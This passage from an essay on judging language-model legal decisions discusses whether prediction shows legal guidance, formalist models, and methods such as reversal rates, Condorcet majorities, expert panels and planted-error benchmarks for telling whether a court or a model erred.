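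The opposite inference, that law guides decisions because they are predictable, is even weaker. A scorer who always favours the home team is predictable but isn't applying the scoring rule. Stiglitz's model forecast the June cases best, and many of those divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. Someone who knows those lines can predict the vote without knowing what the law requires.

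A forecast can also come too late to guide anyone. Stiglitz cites Lon Fuller's story of an incompetent king, Rex, whose subjects complain that they need to know the rules in advance so they can act on them. The landlord needs to know by day 30 whether mailing is enough. Knowing that the Supreme Court usually reverses can't help him, because he doesn't yet know what a lower court will say. He also has no transcript of oral argument, and without one Stiglitz's model did no better than "always reverse" at predicting which side would win. A better test of guidance would have the forecaster predict whether a court would find the conduct lawful, given only the conduct and the law as it stood on that day.

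Stiglitz can reply that the Supreme Court hears some of the least predictable disputes in the country, so if a model can forecast four in five of them, ordinary law is probably much more predictable. That seems right, although it would be better to test this on ordinary disputes, where the justices' politics can't explain a model's accuracy. His argument is stronger when prediction fails. If well-informed lawyers and good models all fail to predict how courts will treat some kind of conduct, people get little guidance about it from the law, whether or not a perfect judge could find the right answer.

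### Is a formalist model a better judge?

Posner and Saran found that language models often applied the law more strictly than the judges did. They wrote that whether this makes the models better judges may depend less on progress in AI than on old puzzles about the nature of law. Jack Kieffaber is more confident, arguing in an article that Hasday cites that robot judges will be better than humans at textualism, the practice of following the words of a law, because they will be more predictable.

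"Formalist" is used in two senses in this debate. Posner and Saran mean a judge who applies the law and ignores irrelevant facts such as a defendant's charm. Hart used the word for the vice of pretending that a rule has settled a question when it hasn't. A model could be a formalist in only the first sense. It would apply clear rules strictly, and its output would indicate openly when a rule did not settle the question and a choice was needed.

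The case for the model is good where the rule is clear, as Wyoming's rule for car accidents was. If GPT-5 applies the rule every time and some judges don't, it is better than they are at that part of the job, and neither Hart nor Dworkin would have much reason to disagree. The judges may have noticed an injustice the rule-makers overlooked, but then they should be able to say what it was and why they had the authority to correct it. A judge who had confused where the two friends lived could not give either explanation.

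Where a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, applying it strictly can't make the decision more accurate. If a model always treats "return" as meaning "put into the tenant's hands", its decisions in deposit cases will be consistent, but that reading is a policy choice, made for every landlord in the state before their cases are examined. Hart described this as settling questions "in the dark". For Dworkin, the model's decision could be wrong if a better reading of the precedents favoured the landlord.

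A formalist can reasonably reply that rigid rules let people plan, lead judges to treat similar cases alike and leave changes to elected legislators, and that these benefits may be worth some bad results. Hart agreed that every legal system has to balance certainty against the freedom to deal with new cases as they arise. A state that wanted more certainty in deposit disputes could give them to a strict judge, human or artificial. That would be a policy reason to prefer the strict judge, but it wouldn't show that the judges who had been using their discretion were making mistakes.

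Reading the words strictly can even lead a judge away from the law. Baseball's written strike zone is three-dimensional, so a pitch that clips the bottom of its front edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, which Hasday notes is closer to what players and fans expect. An automatic system that follows the written definition would mark the umpires wrong. But if everyone in the game has long accepted the umpires' version, it may, on Hart's account, have become the rule. Similarly, if a state's courts have departed from the literal meaning of a statutory phrase for fifty years, a model trained to follow the statute's words could wrongly count their settled law as error.

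## Finding evidence on whether the court or the model erred

Theories of law differ on hard appeals, but many mismatches between the model and the court have an ordinary explanation that a careful reader can find in the case file. It makes sense to look for those explanations first, because then fewer cases depend on which theory is right.

### Sorting the mismatches

Suppose a model's outcomes differ from the court's in 20 of 100 appeals. The researcher has already corrected the labels and checked that the model gives stable answers. The table shows five kinds of mismatch, how to recognise each, and how many of each the researcher finds. The numbers are invented.

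| Kind of mismatch | Sign | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The court answered a different question | The opinion rests on a ground the model wasn't asked about, or sends the case back without deciding the question in the briefs, as in *DeVillier* | 4 |
| The model lacked material | The opinion relies on a document or precedent missing from the model's file, and the model's answer changes when the researcher adds it | 3 |
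| The model misstated the law or the record | A source doesn't exist or doesn't support the model's claim, and the answer changes when the researcher corrects the mistake | 6 |
| Both answers are defensible | Both opinions survive a check of their sources, and lawyers who don't know the result disagree | 5 |
| The court overlooked controlling law | A statute or binding precedent in force on the day of the decision settles the point, and the opinion doesn't deal with it | 2 |

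Rerunning the model after correcting an error matters because a bad opinion can still reach the right result. If the model cites a case that doesn't exist but gives the same answer after a correction, the false citation didn't cause its disagreement with the court. When adding missing material, the researcher should supply the original document, not the court's description of it.

A court that leaves a statute out of its opinion hasn't necessarily overlooked it. The judges may have left it out because neither side raised it, or because both sides agreed that it didn't apply. To find out, the researcher should read the briefs and any petition asking the court to reconsider. If the losing side pointed out the statute and the court then changed its decision, that is strong evidence of an oversight. A refusal without comment doesn't settle whether the court overlooked the statute.

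Counting every mismatch as the model's mistake gives an error rate of 20 percent. But in four of the mismatches, the model and the court answered different questions, so those cases should be excluded, along with any matches that have the same problem. If there are six such matches, 90 appeals remain. The model made a mistake or lacked material in nine of them, or 10 percent. Excluding the three cases with missing material lowers the rate to 7 percent. The 10 percent figure is more useful to a law firm buying a complete system, which should find the relevant documents, and the 7 percent figure to someone who wants to know how well the model reasons.

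The court erred in two of the 90 cases, or about 2 percent. Anyone who thinks, like Dworkin, that even the five defensible cases have a right answer must count each of them as an error by either the court or the model. The model's error rate could then be anywhere from 10 to 16 percent, and the court's from 2 to 8 percent.

So far the researcher has looked for errors only among the mismatches, but the model and the court can also agree and both be wrong, which counts towards both error rates. Suppose the researcher rereads 20 of the 74 remaining matches and finds one such case. That suggests there are about four among the 74. The model's error rate would then rise from 10 to 14 percent, and the court's would triple to 7 percent. This estimate is very rough, since one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate between 1 and 24 percent.

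One person sorted all these cases, knowing which opinion came from the court. Someone who trusts judges could easily move the last two cases in the table into the "defensible" row, and someone who admires the model could move cases out of it. The researcher needs evidence from outside the two opinions to settle such cases.

### Agreement with a higher court

Hasday describes three ways to show that a machine is more accurate than a human judge: everyone concerned may simply accept that it is, it may do better on an agreed measure, or it may follow a process that people trust to produce accurate decisions.

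Baseball's automated umpire won acceptance in the first way. To explain why, Hasday separates clear cases, on which all fully informed judges would agree, from unclear ones, where they would still differ about the rule, the facts or both. In his account, a consensus can form if

A × (C − D) > B,

where A and B are the numbers of clear and unclear cases per hundred, and C and D are the shares of clear cases that the human and the machine get wrong. With 95 clear pitches, an umpire who misses 8 percent of them and a machine that misses none, the left side is 7.6. That is more than the five unclear pitches, so the machine would come out ahead even if it got all five wrong and the umpire got them all right.

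Appeals are unlikely to pass this test. If 70 of every 100 were clear and a model decided all 70 correctly, judges would have to get more than 43 percent of the clear ones wrong for appeals to pass. Hasday thinks asylum claims and foreclosures may come closer to baseball, because lawyers do less to select which ones reach a judge.

The second way requires agreement on what a decision is for and how to measure success. Even in bail cases, critics object that someone who misses a hearing because of a medical emergency hasn't fled, and that arrest figures partly reflect where the police patrol. For courts in general, Hasday proposes measuring how often a higher court agrees, as the legal system already does. Model judges and human judges would work at the same level, and the group that the higher court reversed less often would count as more accurate.

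This comparison is fair only if cases go to the two groups at random. Otherwise the model might have a low reversal rate because it got the routine appeals. The higher court must also choose at random which decisions to review. The US Supreme Court, which picks its own cases, reviews only about 0.1 percent of the decisions of the courts of appeals. Hasday suggests that a top court could take a random sample of cases, or that legislators could create a new level of court to do so.

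He also excludes cases in which the higher court openly overrules its own precedent. In the icy staircase case, for example, the state's court of appeals was right to follow the 1974 decision, even though the supreme court then reversed. But he keeps cases in which critics say the higher court ignored a precedent that applied, because he treats that court as the final judge of whether it applied. This assumes that the higher court did not overlook controlling law, which is what a researcher may be trying to find out.

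Hasday suggests that a test using models as judges might work at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions on the written record. The Board had 23 members when he wrote and received nearly 30,000 appeals a year, about five per member per working day. In 2005 a federal appeals court said its own panels had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40 percent of cases over the previous year. Under one version of the plan, some members would move up to a new reviewing court, models would fill their seats, and the new court would check a random sample of decisions by the models and the remaining members.

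Random review is especially important here because the immigrants are the ones who take the Board's decisions to the federal courts. If those appeals were the only check, a model that granted every claim would hardly ever be reversed. The reviewing judges should not know whether a person or a model made the decision, and they would have to decide each case afresh, because upholding a decision under a deferential standard means only that it was acceptable.

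The Board has enough cases for a good test. If 20 percent of human members' decisions were reversed and 15 percent of the models', the new court would need to review about 900 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those 1,800 decisions are a small part of the Board's yearly caseload, but reviewing them would be a lot of work for a court whose members all sit together, as Hasday proposes.

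The method can't be used for a top court, because no higher court can reverse it. Hasday acknowledges this and suggests that people might regard a top court as more accurate if most of its decisions were unanimous or nearly so. But nine justices can make the same mistake, so unanimity doesn't show which is wrong when a model disagrees with a unanimous court. The method therefore can't be applied to the Supreme Court cases that Unikowsky gave to Claude.

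### What most judges would have decided

Hasday's third way relies on a result known as the Condorcet Jury Theorem. Suppose n people, with n an odd number, each choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their choices are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

adding up the terms for every k greater than n/2. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of nine 73 percent. With p above one half, adding more people brings the majority closer to certainty.

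A model could apply this by predicting how every judge on a court would rule and then giving the majority's answer. Hasday sets four conditions. The decision must have two possible outcomes, there must be a defined group of equally qualified judges, they must decide independently, and each must be equally likely to get the case. A motion to dismiss a lawsuit, which one randomly assigned trial judge decides, meets these conditions fairly well.

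Even then, it isn't obvious how to count the predictions. In one of Hasday's examples, Judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, and Judge C is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's more likely vote gives two to one for granting, but a randomly chosen judge has a five-in-nine chance of denying it. Hasday prefers the second method in theory, but worries that it gives predictable judges too much influence.

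The conditions fit appeals less well. Two judges on a panel of three can outvote the third even if most of their court would side with the third. If many judges sit together, they influence one another, so their votes aren't independent. The most important question in an appeal is often how broad a rule to announce, which isn't a choice between two answers.

A more basic difficulty is that Condorcet's jury theorem favors the majority only when each judge is more likely than not to be right on the particular question. Judges may be right about most questions and still share a misreading of one statute. If each has only a 40 percent chance of reading it correctly, a majority of nine judges voting independently will be right 27 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure. The theorem doesn't show which statutes judges are likely to misread.

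In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) uses a similar idea to find questionable decisions by appeal panels. He defines the "degree of error" in a ruling as the share of all possible panels that would have decided the case the other way after careful study. If a panel reverses when only 10 percent of panels would, its decision has a 90 percent degree of error.

Nobody can put one appeal before every possible panel, so Copus estimated the share with machine learning. He trained a model on 16,357 civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 1996 to 2010 and tested it on 1,890 from the next two years. The model used facts such as the subject of the case, who had won below, the trial judge's identity and each side's type of lawyers. Given one reversed appeal and one affirmed appeal, it gave the reversed one a higher chance of reversal about 70 percent of the time.

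The unusual decisions attracted more criticism. Among published opinions, the dissent rate rose by 0.3 percentage points with each extra percentage point in the estimated degree of error. Where the estimate was above 70 percent, 29 percent of decisions had a dissent, compared with about 17 percent of all published decisions in his data. Later courts were also more likely to overturn or criticise the unusual decisions.

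This is good evidence that the method finds decisions other judges dislike, though Copus calls it strong evidence that the method can find erroneous ones. A dissent shows that one judge disagreed, and the dissenter may be wrong. Copus concedes that the model will reproduce any fault in a court's shared idea of error. His model also didn't analyze the legal arguments. A panel may have departed from the usual result because the appellant found an excellent argument that earlier appellants had missed.

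The first version of the model also never estimated the chance of reversal at more than 61 percent, so no affirmance could have a degree of error above that. Almost all the decisions with a degree of error above 70 percent must therefore have been reversals. A court using the system would get many warnings about appeals it had wrongly allowed but very few about those it had wrongly rejected.

The method is still useful for studying mismatches. Copus cites research finding that at least 40 percent of the Ninth Circuit's civil cases could have come out differently before another panel. If a model disagrees with a panel that was an outlier, the mismatch may have more to do with the choice of judges than with the model. Such a mismatch shows inconsistency in the court, but to show an error, someone still has to read the case and find what the panel got wrong. Copus similarly recommends that judges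 take a second look at the flagged decisions and decide the merits themselves.

For criminal sentences, researchers can use an average where Hasday would use a majority. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The study used the judges' average sentence as its standard, although it notes that nobody knows the correct one. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to this average. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges, and that a model that beats this minimal standard is closer to "any plausible ground truth".

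A model that always gave the judges' average sentence would be at least as close to the right sentence, whatever that is, as the judges are on average. A model that departs from the average even slightly has no such guarantee. Suppose half the judges give four years and half give eight, so the average is six, and a model always gives five. The model is one year from the average, while every judge is two years from it. But if the right sentence is ten years, the model is five years short and the judges are four years short on average. The judges do better on average whenever the right sentence is above seven years.

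The study's results are good evidence that the models were more consistent than the judges. Whether they were also more accurate depends on whether judges as a group sentence too harshly, too leniently or about right, and the judges' own average can't show which.

### Asking experts which opinion is better

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the correct decision in each case. A computer would compete against human judges at writing opinions, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would decide which opinions were more persuasive. Volokh argues that if the computer regularly won, and if the system were secure against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge. One of the paper's principles is "Evaluate the Result, Not the Process", so it wouldn't matter whether the computer understood what it had written.

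Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father pushing a baby stroller in a park where Hart's rule bans vehicles. You are sure the father has done nothing wrong. You then read a brilliant opinion against him, which persuades you that the case is close but doesn't change your mind, and a one-line opinion in his favour, which has no effect on you. The first opinion was more persuasive, yet you still think the second is right.

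Volokh has a partial answer, because he considers an opinion persuasive if it leads the reader to conclude that the result is legally correct. By that standard, the brilliant opinion wasn't persuasive. But a stronger version of Hasday's objection still applies, since a better opinion might have convinced you completely and been wrong. He adds that people often disagree about who counts as an expert, although that would apply to almost any human review.

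In Unikowsky's experiments, Claude could write a convincing opinion for a result that he had chosen, so experts might prefer a model's opinion for its writing rather than its result. A fairer competition would have the model and a human judge each write two opinions in every case, one for each side. Experts who prefer the model's opinion whichever side it takes are rewarding good writing, but if they favour the same result whoever writes the opinion, their preference is evidence about the case. Volokh's test could then help show whether the court or the model erred when they disagree, though a panel of retired judges might still share the court's mistakes.

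### Planting errors in judgments

Researchers can know which judgments contain errors by inserting the errors themselves. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took real Chinese criminal judgments and altered some of them. In one example, they changed a conviction for contract fraud to one for ordinary fraud. In others, they left out a charge, disregarded a mitigating or aggravating factor, or moved a prison term or fine outside the legal limits. Three graduate students prepared the data after a prosecutor explained the common kinds of error to them. The dataset has 8,700 judgments.

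Fourteen language models then had to say whether each judgment contained an error, name the type and correct it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was right about whether there was an error 92 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 was right 86 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower for correcting the errors, with Qwen3-Max the best at 74 percent and GPT-5.1 at 51 percent.

The labels assume that every unaltered judgment was correct, but people build such tools because real judgments contain mistakes. If a model flagged an error in an unaltered judgment, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. The labels are most reliable for judgments altered to break a fixed limit. If the law allows a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 yuan, a fine of 20,000 is wrong whatever the original judge did. The choice between two similar charges is more open to argument, and there the label depends on whether the original court chose correctly.

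A planted error may also be easier to find than a natural one, because it can contradict the rest of the document. Qwen3-Max's accuracy was 97 percent when Li and colleagues altered the judgment but kept the original reasoning, and just under 95 percent when they altered the reasoning too. A court that has misread a statute usually writes an opinion consistent with the misreading, so a check for contradictions could miss the error.

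Li and colleagues also report that people did much better than Qwen3-Max on a sample of 150 judgments, but this holds only for correcting errors, where the F1 scores were 70 and 54. For detecting errors, the scores were 49.5 and 48.5. Both are low probably because all 150 judgments contained errors, which leaves one of the two classes empty and limits even a perfect detector to a macro F1 of 50. If so, the people found about 98 percent of the errors and the model about 94 percent, but the sample couldn't show how often either would have marked a correct judgment as wrong.

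Planted errors are a good way to test reviewers, human or machine, before anyone relies on their opinion of real cases. But high scores on planted errors don't establish that a model is right when it disagrees with an appeal court.

### A test that separates the explanations

The researcher with 20 mismatches could combine these methods. Four of the 20 dropped out because the court had answered a different question. The other 16 would go to reviewers, mixed with 16 matches and eight appeals containing planted errors. If the reviewers saw only mismatches, they would expect a mistake in every file.

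Before anyone knows in which appeals the model's prediction differed from the court's decision, the researcher writes down the possible outcomes, the standard of review, the date on which the law applies, what would count as an error and how many reviewers must agree. Nine retired appeal judges or experienced appellate lawyers then read each file separately. They get the briefs, the decision below, the important parts of the record and the law in force at the time, but not the court's opinion or the model's prediction. Each says how the appeal should come out and whether a competent judge could properly reach the other result. Reviewers who recognise a case report it, and someone else reviews that file instead.

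The reviewers see the two opinions only after giving those answers. The opinions are marked A and B in random order, and an editor has given them the same format and similar lengths. The reviewers mark any misstatement of the law or the record and name the source that contradicts it. They may change their minds, but the researcher keeps both the original and revised answers. Another lawyer, who also doesn't know who wrote which opinion, checks the alleged mistakes.

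A reasonable rule would be to find that the court erred only if at least eight of the nine reviewers reject its result as indefensible, both before and after reading the opinions, and the checker confirms a mistake that affects the result. The same rule would apply to the model. If each reviewer decided by coin toss, at least eight would reject the court's result about 2 percent of the time. In a clear case where each reviewer independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, at least eight will be right 77 percent of the time. If the rule instead required five out of five reviewers to agree, all five would be right only 59 percent of the time.

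If nine reviewers each read forty files, they do 360 readings, which take more than 1,000 hours at three hours per reading. A smaller study could use fewer files, but using fewer reviewers would make it harder to tell an error from a case on which lawyers disagree.

For the two appeals in which the court seems to have overlooked a statute, the researcher gives a second group of nine the same files without the statute. If the group with the statute agrees with the model and the group without it agrees with the court, the overlooked statute probably explains why the model and the court disagreed. If both groups agree with the court, the statute mattered less than the researcher thought.

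The planted errors show how far to trust the reviewers. In one file, the opinion might overlook that the appeal was filed after a strict deadline. If the reviewers miss three of the eight planted errors, then when they find no mistake in a real opinion, that is weak evidence that it has none.

Reviewers can still share a court's misreading, especially if they spent their careers applying it. Including some lawyers from other states or from universities would help. Asking all the reviewers beforehand how much weight they give to a statute's literal words, its purpose and past practice would also help. Suppose they reviewed the late deposit check, and those who favour literal words sided with the tenant while the rest sided with the landlord. The mismatch would come from a disagreement about how to read statutes, and adding more reviewers wouldn't settle it.
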